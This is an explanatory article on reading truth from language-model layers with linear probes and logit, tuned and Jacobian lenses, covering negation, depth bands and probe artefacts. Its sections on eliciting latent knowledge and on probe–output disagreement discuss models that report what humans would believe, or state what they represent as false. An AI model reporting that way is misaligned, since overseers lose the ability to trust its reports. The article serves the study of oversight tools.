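# Where in a language model's depth its knowledge can best be read, and why its layers disagree

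## What a layer holds and what it means to read knowledge from it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes the text in a stack of layers, and anyone with access to the model's internals can record the numbers it computes at each layer. Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, on those numbers to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement in it is true. Truth probes can be highly accurate, and some stay accurate when the model's written answer is wrong, so they might help people check models whose answers they cannot verify themselves.

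A probe's results depend on which layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models and found that no single layer suited every kind of statement. Probes at two different layers can also disagree about the same sentence, with one classifying it as true and the other as false. Whether such a disagreement means anything, such as that the model is lying, depends on what each layer contains and what each probe has learned to detect.

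### From a sentence to word scores

One of the statements in that study is "The city of Paris is in France." The study examines Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 32-layer model, most closely. Because models differ in their number of layers, it helps to give depth as a percentage of the stack. Layer 16 of 32, for example, is at 50% depth.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the vocabulary has 128,000 entries and a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average. The Paris sentence has 31 characters, or about eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix.

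These vectors are the starting state of the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use that name for the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in detail. The attention block brings in information from the same position and earlier ones. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the stream, so that at any one position

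h₁₆ = h₁₅ + attention₁₆ + feedforward₁₆.

The vector at layer 16 is thus a running total of the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 16 have added. A probe at layer 16 reads that total, not just what layer 16 added. Elhage and colleagues hold that information persists unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints of components that do this by adding the negative of what they read. A fact that a probe can read at 50% depth may therefore be gone at 90%. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the accumulation as monotonic, with information preserved from layer to layer, which is probably too strong.

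Attention at each position covers only the text up to that point, so nothing at the position of "Paris" can reflect "France" or whether the whole sentence is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for the positions that matter by patching, which means copying vectors from one run of a model into another. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt that asked about the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada", then copied the saved vectors, one at a time, into a run where Chicago replaced Toronto. The vectors that moved the model towards answering TRUE were at the city's name, at the end of the prompt just before the answer, and at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark thought this last group probably held the statement's truth value. Poulis and colleagues also read the final token, which in the Paris sentence is the full stop.

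After layer 32 the model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score (a logit) for each of the 128,000 tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. At the full stop, they are probabilities for whatever comes after the sentence, so they need not show whether the sentence is true. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes the asymmetry behind this: computation takes place in thousands of dimensions, but only what aligns with the unembedding matrix shows up in the prediction. Lenses translate intermediate vectors into the same kind of token scores, while a probe can read any direction, including ones the final step does not use.

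### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where h is the residual-stream vector at one layer and position, w is a list of 4,096 weights and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that a total of 2 gives p = 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The verdict is "true" if p exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.5. Seen geometrically, w is a direction in the layer's activation space, the truth direction, and the probe measures how far along it h lies. (Poulis and colleagues subtract the layer's average vector μ from h and drop b, which amounts to setting b = −w·μ.) Each layer gets its own probe. A 32-layer model therefore yields 32 truth directions, and these need not resemble one another.

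The labels come from outside the model. Marks and Tegmark built the cities dataset by pairing cities with right and wrong countries, so geography determines which statements are true. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 of its 1,594 statements and tested on the other 478. Held-out testing is essential because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can nearly always fit 1,116 training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a further control in which researchers train a second probe on randomised labels and report how much better the real one does.

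A probe that scores well on held-out cities may still be detecting something other than truth. True sentences in this dataset also tend to be more probable. Marks and Tegmark report a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. For the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the correlation is −0.63. A probe that had only learned to detect probable text would score well on the plain sentences and fail on the negated ones. Researchers therefore also test transfer, meaning performance on data that differ from the training set in topic or grammar.

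The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. If half of the 478 test statements are true, there are 239 × 239 = 57,121 true–false pairs, and AUROC is the share that the probe puts in the right order. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on the plain city sentences at layers 4 to 10 (13% to 31% depth) and tested them on negated ones, AUROC fell to about 0. An inverted probe carries as much information as a perfect one, but a user without labels for the new data would not know to reverse its scores. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can reach an AUROC of 1 and still put every statement on the same side of a 0.5 cut-off.

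One way to choose w is logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. It separates training data well, but Marks and Tegmark show that it can tilt w away from the direction of truth to compensate for another feature whose direction overlaps with that of truth.

Difference-in-means requires no fitting because w is just the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark computed such a direction from city sentences and added it to LLaMA-2-13B's activations over false statements about Spanish words. This closed 77% of the gap between how the model classified false and true statements, compared with 13% for the logistic-regression direction.

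Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) present each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then search for a probe whose probabilities for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, minimise [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term favours pairs that sum to one, and the second penalises giving both versions 0.5. The search doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", so someone has to decide that afterwards.

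### Latent knowledge and the two reporters

Latent knowledge is information that a model has and can use, whether or not that information appears in its output. Burns and colleagues tried to expose it by placing wrongly answered questions before a test question, reasoning that a model trained to continue text would continue the errors. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while their probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models they tried were not misled, so the evidence comes largely from UnifiedQA.

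*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the general problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes a sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. A predictor that forecasts this footage correctly must somehow represent the tampering, because the tampering affects the footage. To extract that information, one could attach a second output, a reporter, to the predictor's internal computation and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training cases would have to be simple enough for people to label.

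Christiano and colleagues imagine two reporters that might result. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The human simulator is an example of simulated reporting, in which a model reports what some character or observer would say instead of what the model itself represents as true.

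Both reporters give the same answers to questions that people can check, because a person watching the footage would believe what happened. Training only compares answers with labels, so both reporters incur the same loss. Mistakes by the labellers would even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. The reporters differ only where the footage fools people, and in those cases nobody can supply reliable labels.

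Christiano and colleagues argue that even with a better-informed labeller, such as a person who planned the tampering, training could produce a simulator of a more careful human who checks for every trick a person might devise. That reporter would still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands. Their worst-case argument shows that this kind of training does not guarantee a translator, but it does not establish how often a simulator would emerge.

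The ambiguity also applies to the Paris sentence, which is true and almost universally believed. Marks and Tegmark concede that their uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from common belief, so a perfect AUROC on city sentences is consistent with either. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) study this problem using models trained to answer differently depending on a name in the prompt. They look for context-independent knowledge, a representation of the correct answer that stays the same even when the context changes the model's answer.

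Christiano and colleagues give informal criteria for "knowledge" but no formal definition. The criteria include that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question, and that the model does better at its task because of this tracking. Probe accuracy is evidence only of the tracking. As Belinkov stresses, a property can be decoded from a layer even if the model never uses that property there, so evidence of use has to come from interventions like the one with Spanish words.

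### Three kinds of disagreement

Layer disagreement occurs when two probes for the same label, at different depths, classify the same input in opposite ways. In the results of Poulis and colleagues, for example, a probe trained on plain city sentences at 25% depth will tend to classify "The city of Paris is not in Australia." as false, while one trained on the same sentences at 78% depth will tend to classify it as true. This disagreement cannot involve a lie, because the model is only processing the sentence and has asserted nothing. Some disagreements may arise only because the probes have different cut-offs. AUROC ignores the cut-off, so two probes that rank statements identically can still classify a borderline one differently.

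A probe can also disagree with the model's output. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its hidden states favours "no". The study compared probes with direct answers for GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three question sets. Most mismatches arose where the probe or the model had low confidence. Mismatches where both had high confidence and the probe was right, which earlier writers had described as deception, were common on only one set, and there the probes also made many errors. Part of the probes' advantage came from training on labelled examples. Once Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question–answer pairs, its direct answers beat the probe on two of the three sets. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the proportions may not carry over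 to newer ones. The probes read the final layer, so a probe and the output can disagree without any difference in depth.

Finally, a probe can be wrong about the world even when it reads the model's state accurately, because the model may never have learned the fact or may have learned it incorrectly. A probe can also be wrong because it detects something other than truth.

The three are logically connected but not interchangeable. When probes at two layers disagree on a yes-or-no label, exactly one is wrong about the world, and if the model has given an answer, exactly one contradicts it. Two probes that agree can still both be wrong, or both contradict the model's answer.

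### What the label stands for

Probes described as detecting truth or honesty also differ in what they predict. Marks and Tegmark, like Poulis and colleagues, predict whether a statement the model reads is true. Other work predicts whether the model's own answer is correct. Probes of the second kind can succeed without any representation of the right answer, for example by detecting that a question is hard. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted a model's errors without assigning a probability to any particular answer.

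Lie detection is a third target. A model lies when it makes a statement that it represents as false, so the label depends on the model's internal state as well as on the facts. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so, it makes a false statement and gives an incorrect answer, but it does not lie. If the same model answered "Canberra" in order to mislead, it would be lying even though its answer was correct.

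A model may also say something false because it was told to. Marks and Tegmark mention a model that is told to answer incorrectly when asked which country Paris is in, and replies that Paris is in Egypt. The reply is false, and if the model represents Paris as being in France, the reply also meets the bare definition of a lie. But the model did what the user asked, and Marks and Tegmark class this as compliance rather than deception. A truth probe that flags the reply as false is working properly, but the flag is not evidence that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

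## How the reading method shapes what each layer seems to know

Probes at two depths can disagree because the model represents something different at each depth, or only because of how the probes read each layer. Both probes and lenses can miss a fact that a layer contains.

### Information and readability

Each layer computes its output from fixed weights and the previous layer's output, so the vectors across all positions at layer 17 cannot contain more information about the text than those at layer 16. This is the data-processing inequality. By this measure alone, the embeddings would be as good a place as any to read whether a statement is true. Someone with an atlas and the embeddings of "The city of Paris is in France" could work out the answer. Later layers add computation, which can leave the result in a form that a simple probe can read.

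An example with two bits makes the difference exact. Suppose layer 16 stores bits a and b in separate coordinates, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe can read either bit perfectly, but not their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. A probe w₁a + w₂b gives the two positive cases the scores w₁ and w₂, and the two negative cases 0 and w₁ + w₂. Whatever the weights, AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the feed-forward block of layer 17 computes

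a + b − 2·max(0, a + b − 1)

and writes the result to a third coordinate. The formula equals the exclusive-or in all four cases, so a probe on that coordinate has an AUROC of 1. Yet layer 17 contains no information about the text that layer 16 lacked.

Truth under negation has the same structure. A statement is true when either the plain claim in it is correct or the sentence negates that claim, but not both. If a layer made only those two properties readable, a probe trained on sentences without negation would learn to detect correct claims and would rank false negated sentences above true ones. Poulis and colleagues found this reversed ranking at 13% to 31% depth, although a probe that detected probable text could also produce it.

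Usable information is a measure of what a limited reader can extract. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, define it for a label Y and a vector h as

I(h → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | h).

Usable information is H(Y) − H(Y | h), where H(Y) is the average surprise, in bits, of the best predictor without access to h, and H(Y | h) is the average surprise of the best predictor with access to it. Both predictors must come from a chosen family, such as linear classifiers. For the exclusive-or, usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits at layer 16 and 1 − 0 = 1 bit at layer 17. Ordinary information, which allows any predictor, is 1 bit at both layers.

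Ju and colleagues measured usable information in the chat versions of Llama 2. For each of 50 facts, they had ChatGPT write 100 passages supporting the correct answer to a question about the fact and 100 supporting a wrong answer. After the model read a passage and the question, a linear probe on one of the question's tokens predicted which kind of passage the model had read. They chose this measure over accuracy because accuracy was already high at layers that differed visibly in how well they separated the two groups. At the question's last token, usable information rose with depth, especially in the early layers, though in the 70-billion-parameter model it rose slowly and fell slightly in the last few layers.

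The data-processing inequality applies to all positions taken together, but a single position can gain information from earlier ones through attention. In the question "What is Mike Flanagan's occupation?", Ju and colleagues found high usable information at low layers on tokens such as "Mike" and "occupation", while tokens such as "What" acquired it only at higher layers. If a probe that reads one position, as truth probes usually do, improves with depth, its score alone therefore can't show whether information arrived from earlier positions or information already there became linearly readable.

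### The logit lens

Lenses need no labels. They reuse the model's own final step (normalisation and the unembedding matrix W). The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that step to an intermediate vector. At layer 16 of a 32-layer model, it computes

softmax(W · norm(h₁₆)).

When the logit lens is applied at layer 16, it treats everything that layers 17 to 32 add to the residual stream as zero. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the underlying assumption is that a concept at layer 16 already lies along the direction it will have at the output. All layers would then share one coordinate system.

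That assumption often fails. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B with the logit lens before layer 21 of 32. For two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token at more than half the layers.

Readouts that look sensible can still be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averages at the final layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes. A word's probability may therefore seem to rise from layer to layer only because the lens sets it too low at early layers.

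### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, translates each layer's coordinates before applying the final step:

softmax(W · norm(A₁₆h₁₆ + b₁₆)).

The matrix A₁₆ and the vector b₁₆ are specific to layer 16. Training adjusts them until the readout matches the model's final output distribution as closely as possible. The tuned lens therefore allows coordinates to change between layers, on the assumption that one linear map and one constant shift per layer can undo the change for every text. Its readouts had far less bias than the logit lens's and predicted text much better. Belrose and colleagues also detected prompt injections from how the readouts changed across layers.

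Belrose and colleagues argue that training does not reward the lens for learning information the model lacks, because the training target is the model's own output and not a set of correct answers. But the model produces that output after all 32 layers, so the lens at layer 16 can learn to predict what layers 17 to 32 will compute. Suppose layer 16 represents "France" and "capital", and layer 24 retrieves "Paris". In the training texts, those two representations often precede the output "Paris", so mapping them to "Paris" reduces the training loss. The lens then shows "Paris" at layer 16, eight layers before the model retrieves it.

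Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to reach the answer "red" by way of "Mars". The tuned lens showed "red" as its top token from 38% depth onward, and intermediate concepts like "Mars" appeared at lower ranks or not at all. They also found that in the first third of the model, the matrix A was close to the identity and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b. Since b is the same for every input, that advantage is not evidence of what those layers represent.

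### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a third method, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. It asks how a small change to an intermediate vector would change the final vectors. For one text, the answer is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one entry for each pair of an intermediate and a final coordinate. The lens uses the average

J₁₆ = mean of ∂h₃₂(t′) / ∂h₁₆(t),

taken over positions t, over the same and later positions t′, and over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. (For Sonnet 4.5 the derivatives stop at the second-to-last layer, which gave slightly cleaner readouts.) The readout is

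softmax(W · norm(J₁₆h₁₆)).

The Jacobian lens allows coordinates to change with depth. It derives the translation between them from cause and effect inside the model instead of fitting it to the output, and it assumes that a single average map describes a concept's effect across contexts. Setting the lens's matrix J₁₆ to the identity gives the logit lens.

The averaging is meant to stop the lens from showing words that later layers have yet to derive. Strengthening "France" at layer 16 makes "Paris" more likely when the text is about to name a capital, and other words more likely when the text is about wine or football. In all these contexts, it also makes the model more likely to produce "France" itself, so mainly that effect remains after averaging.

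Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offers another reason in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited. In his account, a regression estimates what the final layer will probably contain when the model is thinking about, say, basketball, so the result includes everything that tends to follow from that thought. A derivative instead measures the effect of a change too small to set off further processing.

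The lens behaved as intended when Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the lens's ranking, 21 reached first place at around 71% depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the intermediate results affected the answer at the same depths.

The theoretical case is less settled. A derivative passes through all the later layers, so it includes some of what they do. Stein's lemma implies that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution and fully determined the output, the average Jacobian would equal the matrix that a least-squares regression fits. The Jacobian lens would then read ahead as that regression does. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the lens as an expectation over anticipated outputs and examines how well it approximates the best possible readout. In *A Mathematical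 Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ostrow, Qian and colleagues reject a least-squares account by Yan and colleagues because real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

In practice the methods behave differently. Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens" from average activations, motivated by Stein's lemma, and that lens did sometimes show the answer too early. The claim that the Jacobian lens avoids reading ahead therefore depends more on such comparisons than on a proof.

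Ostrow and colleagues also worked out which directions the averaging favours. The strength of the lens's response to a direction is the product of three factors: the size of the direction's effect on the final layer, how steady that effect is across later token positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. Their example of an inconsistent effect is a prompt that adds the rule "today is opposite day", which changes how the model has to process everything else. In tests on four open models, the lens's leading directions scored higher on all three factors than random directions did.

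The third factor matters for reading truth. If a representation of "this statement is false" pushes the model towards "no" in half of all contexts and towards "yes" in the other half, the two effects cancel in the average. A linear probe might still read that representation easily.

The best lens depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts that each required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts most reliably on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst. Two researchers using different lenses could therefore examine the same layer and disagree about whether the model had already reached its answer.

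### Three depth bands

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to divide Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's readouts are noisy and mostly meaningless. From about 38% to 92% depth, they contain abstract concepts that persist over many tokens and need not appear in the input or the output. In the last few layers, they switch to the word the model is about to produce.

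In one example, the model was prompted to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the readout changed across the layers from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the final layers it became "edly", the rest of the word being copied.

Several measures change at similar depths:

| Measure | First third | About 38% to 92% | Last few layers |
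|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's predicted next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
| How sharply the scores peak on a few tokens (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the top token stays the same at nearby positions, relative to chance | Near chance | High | Falls back towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the lens's token directions occupy | Small | Large | Larger still |
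| How strongly the next feed-forward block amplifies those directions, relative to random ones | About 1 | Rises to about 10 times | Falls |

Gurnee and colleagues also counted how many token directions were active at once. The count was near zero in the first third of the layers, then rose and levelled off at about 25. These directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions did, so the lens does not capture most of what a layer represents.

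The boundaries are approximate. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percentage points of depth apart, and note that this makes the transitions look sharper than they are. In some models the change is more gradual.

All of these measures come from the lens itself, so a fault in the lens could produce the same pattern. To check the lower boundary, Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment that did not depend on the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings,

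(1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A.

The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, varied the blend α from 0 to 1, and measured at each layer how far the activation had moved along the line from pure B to pure A. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly, roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% depth onward, it stayed close to one end as α changed, then switched abruptly to the other at some threshold. When the blend was as ambiguous as possible, the later-layer activations for individual sentences mostly fell on one side or the other, not in between.

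This supports the view that something changes in the model at around that depth, but the change doesn't line up closely with the boundary. A more detailed analysis measured how much α had to change to move the activation from 10% to 90% of the way. That range shrank steeply between about 21% and 42% depth, so the model was already settling on one country well before 38%.

### What silence in the early layers means

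Gurnee and colleagues give two possible reasons for the empty readouts in the first third of the layers. Early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a form that the lens cannot read, because an average Jacobian has to bridge the distance from an early layer to the last one.

A layer can carry information even when its readout is empty. In the early layers of the blended-country experiment, the position along the line tracked α, so a linear measure could show which country's embedding dominated. The truth probes of Poulis and colleagues in the same early layers ranked negated sentences backwards, but they were clearly detecting something, even if it was not truth.

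Models that loop through the same layers several times give some support to the idea that the lens itself can fail. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that the standard fitting scheme gave no usable readouts on either of the two looped models it tested. Lenses aimed at nearer target layers worked, and interventions along their directions changed the models' answers in the predicted ways. Distance to the target can therefore make the lens fail, at least in that architecture. Whether it also explains the lack of usable readouts in ordinary models is still open.

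The lens can also miss content inside the middle band. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue passages with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the character count. Claude broke its lines at roughly the right place, but the readouts contained almost no number tokens. Numbers did appear in the readouts when the researchers asked for the count directly.

Another experiment shows that the lens and a linear probe can give opposite results for the same text at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two after removing the lens's directions from the probe, so that each measured a separate part of the representation. An instruction to imagine that a JavaScript snippet was written in Python raised "python" in the lens's ranking but hardly moved the probe for Python code. The reverse also happened with verb tense, where a real past-tense sentence shifted the tense probe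 by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

The vocabulary also limits what the lens can show, because the lens has one direction per token. "Photosynthesis" appears at best as the fragment "phot", and some concepts may have no clear counterpart.

### Review and replication

Nanda's review accepts the central findings that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the Jacobian lens reads it better than the logit lens does. Nanda's team reproduced the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The review is more doubtful about the paper's detailed claims about the memory's structure, including the depth bands, because some of the evidence is ambiguous and may not carry over to other models. It predicts that the lens will miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends using the lens mainly to generate hypotheses.

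Nanda also points out that most of the lens's advantage came from including later positions, where the model may use a concept that it does not need to predict the next word. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, versions that considered only the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

In an independent test on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the new Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference.

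This result is weaker evidence than it first appears. Gurnee and colleagues had already found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token, and Belrose and colleagues report that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. The test also didn't look for intermediate concepts, which the Jacobian lens is mainly meant to find. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to dismiss because its design should have helped there. The depth bands are best treated as a finding about large recent models, and their exact boundaries as specific to Sonnet 4.5.

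### Artefacts of trained probes

Probes trained on labels avoid the vocabulary problem but have others. One is that a probe with thousands of weights can learn associations of its own, which the control probes mentioned earlier, trained on randomised labels, are meant to detect. Hewitt and Liang, whose control tasks Ju and colleagues describe, measure this problem by selectivity, which is the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's.

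A control probe can be tested on held-out data only if its random labels depend on something that recurs. In a set of sentences about cities, for example, each city could have one random label for all its sentences. Suppose the truth probe scores 90% and the control probe 85% at layer A, while at layer B they score 88% and 55%. The truth probe is more accurate at layer A, but its selectivity there is only 5 points, compared with 33 at layer B, so it may be recognising cities. This is a particular risk in early layers, whose representations are still close to the identity of the input tokens, so a comparison of depths needs a control at every layer.

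Picking the layer with the highest score tends to overstate that layer's accuracy, even when every probe is sound. Suppose 32 probes, one per layer, all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each on the same 200 statements. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would be about 86% on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated and the actual overestimate is smaller. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the layer on one set of statements and reporting its accuracy on another, but the chosen layer can still change from one sample to the next if several are nearly as good.

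The same concern applies to lens studies that count a concept as present if it appears at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words and checked which ones ranked among the lens's top 25 tokens. About six words were present at a time when they took each word's best rank between 38% and 92% depth, but only one or two were present at 79% depth alone. They conclude that different layers can hold different concepts. That is plausible, but searching many layers also makes it more likely that a word reaches the top 25 by chance.

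The token position can change which layer looks best. In the Llama 2 experiments, a probe on "occupation" would have worked best at a lower layer than one on "What". The readable content can also differ from one token to the next. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think about citrus fruits and solve a sum while copying a sentence, fruit words appeared at "ook" and the answer to the sum at "on". Two studies that read different positions may therefore report different best layers for the same model and fact.

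Scores from separately trained probes are not on a common scale. The sigmoid turns a probe's total of 2 into a score of 0.88, and a total of 4 into 0.98. Larger activations at later layers, longer training or a weaker penalty on large weights can each double the total without making the probe more accurate. A rise from 0.88 at 50% depth to 0.98 at 80% depth is therefore not evidence that the model has become more certain. Calibrating each probe on held-out statements, so that about 90% of the statements scored 0.9 are true, puts the scores on a common scale. But this requires labeled statements, and the calibration may not hold for other kinds of text.

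Using one probe at every layer keeps the formula constant, but the coordinates of the activations change from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues tried this with the tuned lens on Pythia 12B. A translator trained at one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest loss. The loss tended to be larger when the two layers' activation covariances were less similar (rank correlation −0.78). So if a fixed probe scores lower at one layer than at another, the coordinates may have changed while the model still represents the same fact.

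## How a representation of truth forms from early to late layers

Early studies of truth directions usually read one layer per model. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on hidden states to classify statements as true or false, and Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on sentences containing "not". In 2023 Marks and Tegmark compared the directions that separated true from false in plain and negated statements about cities. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two directions were opposite in early layers, perpendicular somewhat later, and aligned in later layers. Their main probing experiments still used a single layer. In April 2026 Poulis and colleagues tracked how truth directions change through every layer.

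### When each kind of truth becomes readable

Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks in three groups: factual retrieval, counting and arithmetic. Within each group, every task adds a step to the work of checking a statement. The four models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers), Llama-3.1-8B (32), Gemma-2-2B (26) and Gemma-2-9B (42). These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Example | When a probe can read the truth |
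|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Almost perfectly from about layer 4 (13% depth) |
| Negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Almost perfectly in early to middle layers |
| Conjunction | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Almost perfectly in early to middle layers |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Almost perfectly in early to middle layers |
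| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late; AUROC is 0.82 at layer 25 (78% depth) |
| Double counting, six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: … | Late and imperfectly |
| One arithmetic step | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late; AUROC is about 0.65 at layer 12 (38% depth), with clear separation by layer 25 |
| Two arithmetic steps | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late; true and false overlap heavily at layer 25 |
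| Three arithmetic steps | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late; the overlap is greater still |

At the embedding layer, before any processing, a truth probe that reads a statement's final full stop has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the embedding of a full stop is the same whatever precedes it. Any truth signal at the full stop in later layers must have arrived through attention. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used the embedding layer as a control in a study of 14 small models. When the full stop was removed, the probe read the last word, and AUROC at the embedding layer averaged 0.534 across six models because the last word differs between true and false statements.

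The order of the tasks fits what the model has to do. It only has to retrieve a plain fact, but it has to work out a sum before it can compare the result with the proposed answer. Poulis and colleagues cite other research that places this arithmetic in the middle and late layers. The two-city counting task is only an apparent exception, because a model can solve it without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country. When the researchers lengthened the list to three cities, this shortcut no longer worked and the probe's AUROC dropped from about 1.0 towards 0.8. Adding a fourth and fifth city made little further difference.

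The low scores on the hardest tasks are more difficult to interpret. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could answer the questions, so a model may not have found the answer that the probe was meant to detect. Harder statements are also longer, and the false sums differ from the correct result by only 1 to 10.

Even a simple fact is readable only if the model has learned it. Vicidomini measured this using the dominant direction of the differences between paired true and false statements, an axis that requires no fitting. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axis reached an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts. It reached 0.792 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset that includes obscure facts such as the mother tongue of minor historical figures. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts.

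### Why early probes rank negated statements backwards

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city statements at layers 4 to 10. The probes score almost perfectly on plain statements but rank false negated statements above true ones, so their success on plain statements does not show that these layers represent truth.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that such probes might instead detect "close association", which Paris has with France but not with Australia. Among statements without "not", the true ones are exactly those that pair a city with an associated country. Adding "not" makes true statements false and false ones true but doesn't change the city or country, so a probe that detects association gives "The city of Paris is not in Australia" a low score even though it is true.

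A probe trained on negated statements would learn the same feature with the opposite sign, and it would also do very well on new negated statements. Probes at an early layer could therefore score almost perfectly on both tasks even if that layer has no representation of truth that covers both.

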